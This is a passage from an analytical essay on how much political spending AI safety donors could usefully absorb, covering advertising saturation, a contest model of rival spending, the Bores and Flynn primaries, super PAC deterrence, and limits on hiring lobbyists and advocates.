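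Television can absorb far more money than these channels partly because most of its viewers can't vote in the primary. In the two-million-adult market, a price of $500 per point is $25 per thousand impressions. Only one adult in 20 is a primary voter, so each showing to a primary voter costs 50 cents. In a market of 20 million, the size of New York's, with the same number of primary voters, each showing to one of them would cost $5 at the same price per thousand impressions, against 4 cents for perfectly targeted streaming. A super PAC could spend many millions of dollars on television there without filling the market, but most of the money would pay for showings to people who live in other districts.

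### Where advertising is saturated

The claim that political advertising is already saturated is largely right for battleground markets in the final weeks of a campaign. Another $10 million spent on the Texas Senate race in late October would have increased its advertising total by less than 2%, and the ads would have cost several times what a candidate paid. AI safety donors had little reason to buy there anyway, unless one of the candidates was an unusually valuable champion of their cause.

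The claim is much weaker for primaries, where the AI groups spent most of their money. Primaries take place from March to September, so they don't all compete for airtime in the same weeks, and many are in districts where nobody else is spending much. But some are crowded. Lansing's two largest stations ran nearly 3,000 spots from groups supporting Haley Stevens in the Democratic Senate primary, worth more than $6 million, or over $2,000 each. Abdul El-Sayed's campaign, which narrowly won, bought 572 spots at an average of $161 each. The spots probably differed in timing and audience, so the price gap doesn't precisely measure the super PAC premium.

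Cheap markets without a close statewide race also have advertising space in the autumn. A House candidate there can buy local news slots without bidding against Senate campaigns, and a super PAC should pay a smaller premium. The best opportunities would be in districts that cover much of such a market, so that fewer viewers live outside the district.

Years without federal elections have the most spare airtime. Advertisers spent a record $1.86 billion in 2025, but less than 20% of the advertising was aimed at the midterms, according to the Washington Examiner's *The 2026 campaign ad spending arms race is already underway*. Schwartz (2025) reported in *2026 Races That Picked Up and a Year in Review* that only six of the 2026 races had attracted at least $10 million by mid-December 2025. The Texas Senate race led with $57.6 million for the year, about a tenth of its eventual total.

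Spare airtime in 2027 is useful only if donors can achieve something with it that year, because the effect of advertisements meant to win votes in 2028 would mostly wear off before anyone voted. Introducing a new candidate to donors and local activists, or supporting a state AI bill in the weeks before a vote, could justify some spending. Neither is likely to need tens of millions of dollars in any one state, because the candidate's audience would be small and the campaign for the bill would last only a few weeks.

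## Rival spending and the threat of spending

Opponents can buy advertising too, and they can wait to see what the other side spends before deciding how much to buy. A donor who plans as if rival spending will stay where it is may therefore expect too much from the next million dollars. A standard formula for such contests comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If a candidate's supporters spend x and the candidate's opponents spend y, the chance of winning is

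p = x / (x + y)

and the marginal return, as long as the opponents' spending doesn't change, is

dp/dx = y / (x + y)²

### When the other side responds

Suppose opponents spend $8 million. Supporters who have spent $3 million have a 27% chance of winning, and each extra million adds about 6.6 percentage points. Supporters who have spent $15 million have a 65% chance, and each extra million adds about 1.5 points. At those rates, an additional expected seat costs about $15 million at the lower level of spending and $66 million at the higher one.

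If opponents add r dollars for every extra dollar that supporters spend, the return becomes (y − rx) / (x + y)².

| | $3m against $8m | $15m against $8m |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 27% | 65% |
| Gain per extra $1m, no response | 6.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Gain if opponents add 50 cents per dollar | 5.4 points | 0.1 points |
| Gain if opponents add a dollar per dollar | 4.1 points | −1.3 points |

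The gain disappears when r, the amount opponents add for each extra dollar, reaches y/x, the ratio of their spending to the side's own. Opponents therefore need less money to cancel an extra dollar from a side that has already spent more. They need 53 cents if that side has spent $15 million and $2.67 if it has spent $3 million.

Opponents who care only about the seat also won't keep raising their spending forever as supporters raise theirs. If they would pay up to $40 million to keep the candidate out, they should spend about $8 million when supporters spend $3 million, $10 million when supporters spend $10 million, and slightly less than $10 million when supporters spend $15 million. If supporters spend $40 million, opponents should spend nothing. Opponents who also want a reputation for winning might keep raising their spending anyway.

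Spending by opponents can raise the amount worth spending. Donors who value a seat at $50 million should spend about $6 million if opponents spend $1 million, and $12 million if opponents spend $8 million. But their chance of winning would be only 60% in the second case, compared with 86% in the first.

The formula leaves out nearly everything about candidates and voters. It uses only the ratio of the two sides' spending, so $300 against $800 gives the same 27% as $3 million against $8 million. A weight w can stand for a candidate's other strengths, such as local standing and endorsements, though nobody knows its value before a real primary. The chance of winning is then wx / (wx + y). If w is a quarter, $15 million against $8 million gives a 32% chance instead of 65%, and supporters would have to spend $60 million to get back to 65%.

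### Alex Bores in New York

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district is the best-known case of AI groups spending heavily against each other. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the country's highest income per head, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Its longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the winner of the primary was likely to take the seat. Bores's main opponent in the field of five was Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, also ran.

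Leading the Future moved first, promising in November 2025 to stop Bores and spending $1.1 million against him by 19 February. Public First's Democratic arm was then putting in $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Together, those sums were about 6% of what the AI groups eventually spent. When the total was $2.55 million, both super PACs shared polls with Transformer and claimed to be making a difference, but only Public First's poll showed Bores ahead. An Emerson College poll on 21 May found Bores and Lasher roughly tied, according to The Verge Today.

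The day before the primary, NPR counted more than $15 million from both sides, but the final figure was $27.4 million. That gap is too large for one day's advertising, so NPR's figure probably came from older filings or covered fewer groups. Most of the money arrived in the last four months, but it's unclear how much came in the last few weeks.

Lasher beat Bores by 39.1% to 35%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarises a report in The Verge. The Information reported a margin of about 5,000 votes. Together, these figures imply that about 120,000 people voted, about 43,000 of them for Bores.

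By every count, Leading the Future spent about $8 million. On the other side, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Public First spent roughly $13 million, which fits Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for the two networks together. Bloomberg, carried by NDTV Profit, later put Public First's spending at $15 million. AInauten puts the total for all the pro-Bores super PACs linked to Anthropic at $19.3 million, or about $450 per Bores vote.

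If Bores's side spent $15 million and its opponents spent $8 million, the contest formula gives him a 65% chance of winning. But a super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million supporting Lasher. Including that money lowers Bores's chance to 45%, or to 51% if his side's total is $19.3 million. His defeat is therefore not very surprising under the formula.

Lasher had other advantages. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, as did Governor Kathy Hochul and Bloomberg. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026) describes him as the expected winner. AI may also have been a weak reason to vote for anyone, since it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites. Voters who did care about AI could choose either Bores or Lasher, because Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act and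 supported a moratorium on data centres.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be partly right, but the polls don't show how much of the rise came from the backlash. Little-known legislators often start low and rise as voters hear of them, and Bores had $19 million of friendly advertising as well as $8 million of attacks.

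Lasher's views also affect how much the seat was worth to donors. On election night he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, even suggested that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. If the last million dollars of a $15 million budget raised Bores's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points, spending it made sense only if having him in Congress instead of Lasher was worth at least $66 million to donors. It's hard to justify that figure by their likely votes alone, so most of the value would have to come from Bores's work as a champion of AI safety or from the example his victory would set for other politicians.

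### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Heavy spending failed much more clearly in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th district. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and wanted Congress to prepare for pandemics, lost despite support from Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The PAC had spent $5.8 million by 6 April, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022), and more than $11 million by the primary on 17 May.

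Spending for Flynn totaled $14 million, or $1,217 per vote, according to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022). Spending for the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas, was $101 per vote, which works out to roughly $2.5 million. Salinas got about 37% of the vote, and Flynn came second of nine candidates with about 18%. Based on these spending totals, the contest formula would have given Flynn an 85% chance of winning.

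Flynn was a weak candidate in ways that advertising couldn't fix. Daniel_Eth (2022), who had supported him, acknowledged in *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* that Flynn had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, had few local political connections and had voted in two of the previous 30 elections. Flynn also alienated environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, replied to Eth's post that viewers often saw three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television and still asked her what he had done. She found fewer than ten donations to his campaign from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas.

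The money may have put some voters off. Its source dominated headlines throughout the race, according to *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (Stites and Brynelson, 2022). One observer said in WABE's *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* that the spending "certainly makes some people very angry", though he thought it could buy name recognition.

Eth notes that Bankman-Fried also spent $1 million to $2 million supporting each of several more experienced candidates. Their opponents called them tools of crypto too, and several won or looked very likely to win. He thinks the attack hurt Flynn because voters knew so little else about him, and doubts that voters respond much differently to $10 million of spending than to $2 million. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so, because $10 million buys far more advertisements, and people who see three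 in an hour are more likely to ask who is paying.

The spending for Flynn also prompted spending for his opponent, Andrea Salinas. BOLD PAC, the political arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, put $1 million behind her after House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, backed Flynn. Protect Our Future then spent more than $800,000 attacking Salinas in the last days of the race, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). Greenough objected that those attacks were misleading and made a Republican win in November more likely.

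### What two defeats can show

Nobody knows how Bores or Flynn would have done without the money. Flynn had never run for office and beat seven other candidates. Bores came close to beating a favourite backed by the party establishment. Both may have gained many votes from the early spending and few from the rest, or gained votes at a steady rate as spending rose.

A similar sum accompanied the opposite result in another New York primary, the 2024 race in which AIPAC's super PAC spent nearly $15 million and Representative Jamaal Bowman lost his seat. ABC News' *Jamaal Bowman's loss signals uncertainty* lists other possible causes, including new district boundaries that removed many of his core voters and his setting off a fire alarm in a House building. Neither Bowman's defeat nor Flynn's proves how much influence money has on elections.

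A narrow defeat is consistent with both of the invented response curves for a primary, one of which saturates quickly and the other slowly. Suppose Bores's supporters, after spending $19 million, had wanted to close Lasher's 4.1-point lead by winning over Lasher's voters. They would have needed another $13 million on the quick curve but only $3.5 million on the slow one.

For Flynn, who lost by about 18 points, the corresponding figures are $135 million and $16 million. It's hard to believe that another $16 million of the same advertising would have won him the race, so his defeat is better evidence of saturation than Bores's, at least for a candidate with his weaknesses. The two defeats show that about $15 million can't make up for a poor candidate or guarantee that a good one wins, but they don't show that a good candidate's fifteenth million is wasted.

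### Does concentrated spending defeat itself?

Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety money invites opposition when it flows through a few organisations into a few races. Opponents can easily identify a small cluster of funders, raise money against it and turn its involvement into a scandal. They also have more reason to fight in the same districts, because each side wants to deny the other a publicised win. He thinks a response that attracts enough attention can defeat such spending "with a fraction of the funds". He would prefer donors to build separate organisations with different politics and messages, so that opponents have no single target.

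The contest formula supports part of this. With $19.3 million on one side and $8.2 million on the other, the smaller spender can offset each additional dollar from the larger spender with 42 cents. But the New York race doesn't fit the argument very well. Leading the Future attacked Bores before Public First had spent much, so the $19 million was mostly a response to an attack that cost less than half as much. There is also no good evidence that the $8 million decided the result. Flynn's race looks more like Leicht's description, since BOLD PAC spent about a tenth of what Protect Our Future did, but Flynn might well have lost without that spending.

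Leicht acknowledges the main counterargument, which is that if Public First had left Bores undefended, Leading the Future could have claimed credit for his defeat and used it to frighten every other legislator considering an AI bill. Calvin says in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that Leading the Future went into the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and came out as one that politicians don't much fear. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the result a tactical defeat and a strategic victory. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks this is spin.

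Calvin and Carson have obvious reasons to describe a defeat this way, but Politico also quotes a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who said the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. The network later spent mostly on supporting candidates in safe seats. The argument for defending Bores is quite strong, but it doesn't justify the whole sum. Matching the $8 million would probably have shown that an attack on a champion brings a serious response. The other $11 million has to be justified mainly by how much it improved Bores's chances.

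Political spending can also scare off potential allies. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have turned the strongest state AI laws into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, wonders how many co-sponsors this scared away. He also reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI, which helps groups trying to block new federal rules but hurts donors who need legislators to write them.

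### Fairshake and influence without an attack

A large reserve of money may influence legislators even if none of it is spent against them, because they know it could be. If so, politics could absorb more money than the number of decisive races suggests.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, is the usual example. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave roughly $40 million each toward its $260 million for 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Coinbase and Ripple each gave at least as much. Fairshake spent about 4% of the total attacking Katie Porter. Its advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff and didn't mention crypto, which few voters cared about. She lost the primary in March, and the House passed the industry's bill in May. The newcomers who won seats in November with Fairshake's help weren't in office for that vote, so any influence on it must have come from sitting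 members hoping for Fairshake's support or fearing its opposition. Fairshake was also supporting some of those members.

The industry had another success in July 2025, when President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). Fairshake then spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, more than any other corporate-backed federal super PAC, but the industry still couldn't get the CLARITY Act through the Senate.

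The war chest may not have caused the victories. Porter faced Adam Schiff, a better-known and better-funded Democrat, and might have lost without any attack. Crypto prices had risen sharply, which gave the industry more money for ordinary lobbying and more customers who wanted favorable rules. Trump had also taken the industry's side, so Republicans had a reason to vote for its bills whether or not they feared Fairshake. Legislators had little to lose by agreeing with a rich industry on an issue that voters mostly ignored.

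The CLARITY Act's failure suggests that the threat of spending from a huge reserve couldn't overcome the Senate's 60-vote threshold, though fear of that spending may still have won some votes.

### Leading the Future's attempt to repeat it

Leading the Future followed the same plan, intending to spend up to $125 million on advertisements about subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, without necessarily mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The attack on Bores was partly an exception, since one early advertisement said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

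By the autumn, the network was struggling to keep its donors. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told staff he no longer planned to give a second $25 million. Many OpenAI employees had objected to his support for the network after the Bores race. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he wouldn't give again. The network reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

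Voters were also paying more attention to AI. In November, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That isn't directly comparable with the June survey that ranked AI 29th, because a voter can call many issues major factors. But the network seems to have noticed the change, since it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

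The network also finished with a lot of unspent money. Hashim and Irwin estimate that it had more than $20 million in cash in mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, gives a figure of $34 million across the network and reports that $7.4 million had been spent on general elections by 26 October. If the higher cash figure is right, about $30 million probably remained after the final days of advertising.

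Hashim expects the network to regroup for 2028, and keeping a reserve for that would be sensible, but it spent only a small part of its cash on the many close races available. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the AI super PACs had realised how unpopular the technology had become. If they're right, Leading the Future reached the point where more spending would help it little long before it ran out of money. AI safety donors might not reach that point as soon, because most voters agree with them about regulation.

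### How large a threat needs to be

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one serious attack costs $10 million and lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by five percentage points. A war chest of W million dollars can pay for W/10 attacks. If k legislators defy the group and it picks its targets at random, each of them faces an attack with probability

q = W / 10k, up to a maximum of 1

and the expected loss is 5q points.

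| War chest | Attacks it can pay for | Expected loss if 4 legislators defy | Expected loss if 40 defy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| $20m | 2 | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |
| $40m | 4 | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| $200m | 20 | 5 points | 2.5 points |

A group with $5 million can't pay for a single $10 million attack, so its money deters no one. If only four legislators are likely to defy the group, it needs $40 million to threaten them all, and another $160 million adds nothing. A larger reserve matters only if many legislators might defy the group at once. They would then be fairly safe even from a very rich group, so sponsors of an AI bill have good reason to recruit colleagues before announcing it.

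Legislators also have to believe the group will spend the money. Leading the Future began the cycle by announcing commitments of $140 million, but pledges are less credible once a major donor has publicly withdrawn one. If legislators also think the backlash over Bores has made the group reluctant to attack anyone else, q is close to zero however much money the group has.

Voter support for AI bills also limits the threat. If backing a bill neither wins nor loses a legislator votes, any real chance of an attack may be enough to deter them. If backing it gains them two points, $20 million can still deter four legislators, but barely. If it gains them six points, no amount of money can deter them, because even a certain attack would take away only five. An attack may also do less damage when voters care about AI, since the target can make the attack's sponsor the main issue, as Bores did.

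danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, predicted much of this before the 2026 primaries. When rich donors support only one side, a legislator has to choose between money and voters. When both sides have money, the legislator can safely choose the voters, so the less popular side loses much of its advantage even if it still spends more. He also expected that a fight between two super PACs would make AI more prominent, which would help the side that voters already favoured.

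AI safety donors may therefore get more from a promise to defend legislators than from a threat to attack them. Responding in full to three to five attacks the size of the one on Bores would cost $24 million to $40 million. Donors wouldn't have to supply that sum every year, because any money the group didn't spend would carry over to the next election.

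## Staff, lobbyists and organisations

Between elections, most political money pays for people. A lobbyist might draft an amendment, tell a legislator's staff how a committee is likely to vote on it, or bring in a labour union or a retired general to support it. Other advocates get constituents to phone their representatives. A group can buy more airtime within days if it pays enough, but lobbying and advocacy depend on people congressional staff already trust and on how much time those staff can spare. Offering higher pay adds little to either within a year or two.

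### Helping offices that already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying mostly helps allies do more. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds or buy votes. Shaping a bill takes work, and a legislator has a small staff and many other issues to deal with. A lobbyist who follows one issue full time can supply analysis, a draft speech or a count of likely votes, so the legislator gets further with the same staff.

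Hall and Deardorff think lobbying works like a matching grant, where the recipient also has to contribute. When a lobbyist suggests a good amendment, an aide has to drop other work to develop it and find colleagues who will support it. The lobbyist's help therefore doesn't simply free up time that the office could spend on other issues, such as farm policy.

In a simplified version of their model, an office that spends h hours of its own time on AI can use at most m hours of outside help for each of them:

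most work on AI = h + mh = (1 + m)h

Once lobbyists supply all the help an office can use, another lobbyist is useful only if the office spends more time on AI bills. Perhaps 50 offices matter most for a federal AI bill, counting the 40 to 45 key legislators and a few champions. Suppose each spends ten hours a week on AI bills and can use two hours of help for each of those hours. Together they could use 1,000 hours a week, the work of 25 full-time people. At $500,000 a year each, those people would cost $12.5 million a year. The hours and costs are invented, and the total is probably too high, because some of the 50 will oppose AI safety law and refuse the help.

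Most other offices could use far less. Before AI became an election issue, one advocate estimated that the average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about it. That figure has surely risen, but an aide who handles six other subjects still can't meet a dozen AI groups a month.

The theory also predicts that groups with no campaign money will get meetings if their research is useful. This should help small AI safety groups, whose first few experts may be welcome in offices they have never donated to. The theory is less encouraging about the six or seven Republican senators a safety bill would need. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to avoid opponents and seldom approach the undecided, though they accept that some lobbying changes minds. A more realistic plan might be to find one or two Republican champions and help them persuade their colleagues.

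### What a connection is worth

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimated part of what political connections are worth to a lobbyist. It followed former congressional aides who had become lobbyists between 1998 and 2008, and measured how their revenue changed when the politician they had once worked for left Congress. It compared them with other former aides, tied to the same party and chamber, whose old bosses were still in office. A lobbyist's skills don't suddenly decline when a former boss leaves, so a sudden fall in revenue should mostly reflect the lost connection.

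Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when the senator left the Senate. The drop came within six months, and three years later their revenue was still about 20% lower. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimate that the typical lobbyist lost about $182,000 a year in the value of contracts worked on, not in salary. The loss was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator had sat on Appropriations. Lobbyists whose senators had sat on neither showed no clear loss. The Senate results come from only 88 lobbyists, so the figures for single committees are less certain than the average.

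These results measure what clients will pay for, which may differ from what changes laws. The lobbyists also keep about three-quarters of their revenue, so expertise and other contacts must be worth a good deal. Blanes i Vidal and his co-authors think their findings fit poorly with theories in which lobbyists supply only expertise, and they put Hall and Deardorff's theory among those that leave less room for connections. But both accounts could easily be right if busy aides mostly accept help from people they know.

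A new donor's main problem is that connections are in fixed supply. Only a handful of people have been chief of staff to the chair of any one committee, and a group that wants to hire one has to outbid another client. Democratic lobbyists will probably charge more from January, when their party takes over both chambers. Blanes i Vidal and his co-authors found that Democratic lobbyists earned considerably more when Democrats controlled Congress.

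### Budgets and results

Hiring well-connected people may still not change the law. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 policy issues and found that about 60% of campaigns to change policy failed. Groups' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*, the researchers chose the issues at random, went through 20,000 lobbying reports and interviewed more than 300 people involved.

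They compared whole coalitions as well as single groups, using an index that included lobbyists, lobbying budgets, campaign contributions and membership. Richer coalitions did slightly better, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. One reason is that a powerful coalition tends to provoke another powerful coalition. Another is that existing policy reflects the victories of groups that were strong in the past, so even rich groups find it hard to change.

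This doesn't prove that an extra lobbyist achieves nothing. Groups hire most heavily where they expect the hardest fight, so simply comparing spending with results understates the effect of money, as it does for incumbents' campaign spending. The Cato Institute's review of the book concludes more cautiously that money doesn't bring victory but does ensure that a group can compete. If so, the first few million dollars spent on an issue should matter most, because they pay for its first advocates.

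The study also suggests that donors should be patient. Advocates had worked on 62 of the 98 issues for at least six years. When policy did change, large changes were more than twice as common as small ones, so a group might see no change for years and then get most of what it wanted. A group that hires 40 people for one session of Congress and then dismisses them would probably not have them when policy changed.

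None of this research estimates the return on a dollar of lobbying, so donors would have to guess that too. If spending $10 million a year for three years raised the chance of a major AI safety law by two percentage points, the cost would be $1.5 billion per expected law. Donors who believe the law would noticeably reduce the risk of a catastrophe might gladly pay that. But nobody can estimate the effect to within a point, and if the true effect is one point, the cost doubles to $3 billion.

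### The size of the field

AI safety donors have heard an unreliable comparison of federal lobbying spending in 2025. The $310,000 attributed to the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) is wrong, and the figure of more than $100 million for the AI industry is misleading.

The $310,000 is what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, also a 501(c)(4), has spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024, according to Legis1, a company that sells political data. That is about $1.4 million a year up to early 2026, four or five times the supposed maximum. The group is the best-known safety lobby in Washington, which is a reason to count it even though it also works on subjects such as consumer protection.

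The $100 million figure is plausible as a total for spending on lobbying that involves AI in some way. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025. But federal filings give one total for each client, without a breakdown by subject. Meta's filing for early 2026, for example, covers privacy, encryption and cross-border data as well as AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic also supports some of the rules that other AI companies oppose, though part of its lobbying concerns its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models.

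A narrower comparison uses only companies whose business is mostly AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying, the chipmaker Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. At that rate, OpenAI and Nvidia would together spend just under $10 million a year, about seven times as much as Americans for Responsible Innovation. This leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also have large lobbying operations. Still, a ratio of seven to one is far smaller than one of more than 300 to one, and one rich donor could close the gap with OpenAI and Nvidia for less than $9 million a year.

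| Group | Known activity |
|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.81m on federal lobbying, April 2024 to early 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025 |
| ControlAI | Briefings for over 250 lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany |
| PauseAI US | Over 15 local groups and 100 meetings with policymakers |
| Center for AI Policy (closed) | Over 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years |
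| Anthropic, for comparison | $3.1m on federal lobbying in 2025 |

Lobbying totals leave out most of what these groups do. Encode works on state and federal bills and also tries to organise supporters. The Secure AI Project concentrates on state legislatures and worked with Alex Bores on the RAISE Act. One informed guess put spending on all direct AI safety advocacy at about $20 million in 2025, or 2.5% of AI safety funding, but the true share could have been from 1% to 15%. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action have probably raised the total since then.

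Senior staff are easier to find in the records than budgets. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists among the group's outside lobbyists a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin and a former White House liaison to the House. It also lists an in-house lobbyist, Douglass Calidas, who was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. The research suggests a group should want people like these, though the Manchin connection is probably less useful now because he left the Senate in January 2025.

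Anthropic is looking for similar people. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven lobbyists and more than a dozen bills. The company also hired three outside firms in late 2025 and three more in early 2026, according to Mehlman Consulting. Anthropic may hire lobbyists whom AI safety groups wanted, even when they agree about a bill.

### Short of money or short of people

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. It had campaigned for a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. In about two years it held eight congressional briefings, and three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills. Its supporters blame funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard and for preferring research, which is safer to fund and easier to evaluate. They point out that advocacy got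 perhaps one dollar in 40 of AI safety funding, partly because many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily support a 501(c)(4).

The Center is the best-known example of a group that closed for lack of money, but it also had trouble finding and keeping the right staff. It hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two of its founding team left early. Some people who know the funders think those problems explain the closure better than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy.

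Leicht puts more weight on people. He writes that an organisation can use money well only if it has a reputation and can get things done. He thinks it helps to have spent time in Washington, tested messages and recruited "trustworthy senior operatives with very deep DC reputation". He says that when Anthropic looked for a political group to fund, only a few established ones had credible operatives in charge. He also doubts that pooled donor funds or advice for donors can replace such groups, because hastily assembled coalitions tend to break under pressure.

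These accounts mostly describe different amounts of money. If a field has n trusted senior people, and employing each of them with supporting staff costs c dollars a year, then roughly

useful spending on staff = the smaller of the budget and n × c

With 25 such people at $800,000 each, the limit is $20 million. If donors offer $10 million, half of these people go unfunded, and the advocates are right that the field is short of money. If donors offer $100 million, there is nobody suitable to fund with $80 million of it, and Leicht is right. A donor with $50,000 to give can reasonably assume that the field is short of money, but one with $50 million should worry about running out of suitable people to fund.

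Even small donors have to choose carefully, because groups differ in how much they need money and which gifts they accept. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US were seeking donations, while the Future of Life Institute had received a very large endowment gift and appeared to need little more. ControlAI was recently accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, which suggests it didn't think smaller ones were worth the trouble.

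The strongest evidence against a severe shortage of people comes from research funding. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, roughly tripled its technical grantmaking team and raised its technical grants from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. By its own assessment, the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. Advocacy probably could not grow as fast, because more than ten fellowships train AI safety researchers, whereas advocacy had no equivalent. Most AI safety advocates have over ten years' experience, and there are few junior jobs from which others could work their way up.

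### How fast the field could grow

Suppose each of the 25 senior people works with two junior staff. A senior person costs $500,000 a year and a junior one $150,000, including benefits and office costs, so a team of three costs $800,000 and the field's payroll is $20 million. The senior figure seems reasonable, since Blanes i Vidal and his co-authors cite a 2005 Washington Post report that the best-connected aides could start at about $300,000 as private lobbyists, or roughly $500,000 at today's prices.

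The existing senior people have to find new ones, check their reputations and introduce them to the offices that matter. If each brings in r new senior people a year on average, and a share q of the old ones leave, then

senior people next year = senior people this year × (1 + r − q)

The table assumes that 15% leave each year and that every senior person keeps two junior staff.

| New senior hires per senior person | Yearly growth | Payroll after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Extra spending over 3 years |
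|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15% | $23m | $26m | $30m | $20m |
| 0.50 | 35% | $27m | $36m | $49m | $53m |
| 0.75 | 60% | $32m | $51m | $82m | $105m |

The middle row seems the most reasonable for a field with plenty of money. Even then, the average senior person would have to make a successful senior hire every two years while doing a full-time job. A donor with $100 million could place only $7 million in new staff in the first year. By the third year, the field could use $29 million more than it does at the start. The bottom row might be possible for a while, but a field growing at 60% a year would soon have more newcomers than people who had been there two years. It would then risk repeating the Center for AI Policy's mistakes.

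Higher pay can speed up hiring, but each extra person is very expensive. If doubling senior pay to $1 million raised hiring from 0.5 to 0.6 per senior person, after a year the field would have 36.25 senior people instead of 33.75, and its payroll would be $47 million instead of $27 million. Each extra senior person would have cost about $8 million, mostly because the senior people already there would get the higher pay too. The budget would have more than doubled in a year, which might be mistaken for proof that the field could absorb the money.

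At the growth rate in the middle row, the field would have about 61 senior people after three years, but 50 congressional offices could use only 25 full-time lobbyists. The others would have to work in state capitals, build coalitions or organise constituents. That work may be just as valuable, but a lobbyist who knows the Senate Commerce Committee may not be useful in the California legislature.

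### Finding more people

Hiring lobbying firms is the quickest way to get extra help, since a group can sign a contract in weeks. Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, or about $2 million a year, and had at least six firms at some point that spring. Americans for Responsible Innovation paid its three main firms $980,000 in total. At around $330,000 a year each, ten more firms would cost only $3.3 million a year. Lobbyists at these firms divide their time among many clients, and some firms will refuse the work because they already represent an AI company.

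Campaign staff can be hired within months, particularly now that the midterms are over. They can organise volunteers and run a pressure campaign for a state bill, but most have never taken a bill through a committee. The aides of defeated and retiring members know how to do that, though their connection to their old boss has just lost much of its value. The law also bars senior Senate aides from lobbying anyone in the Senate for a year after they leave, and senior House aides from lobbying their former office or committee for the same period.

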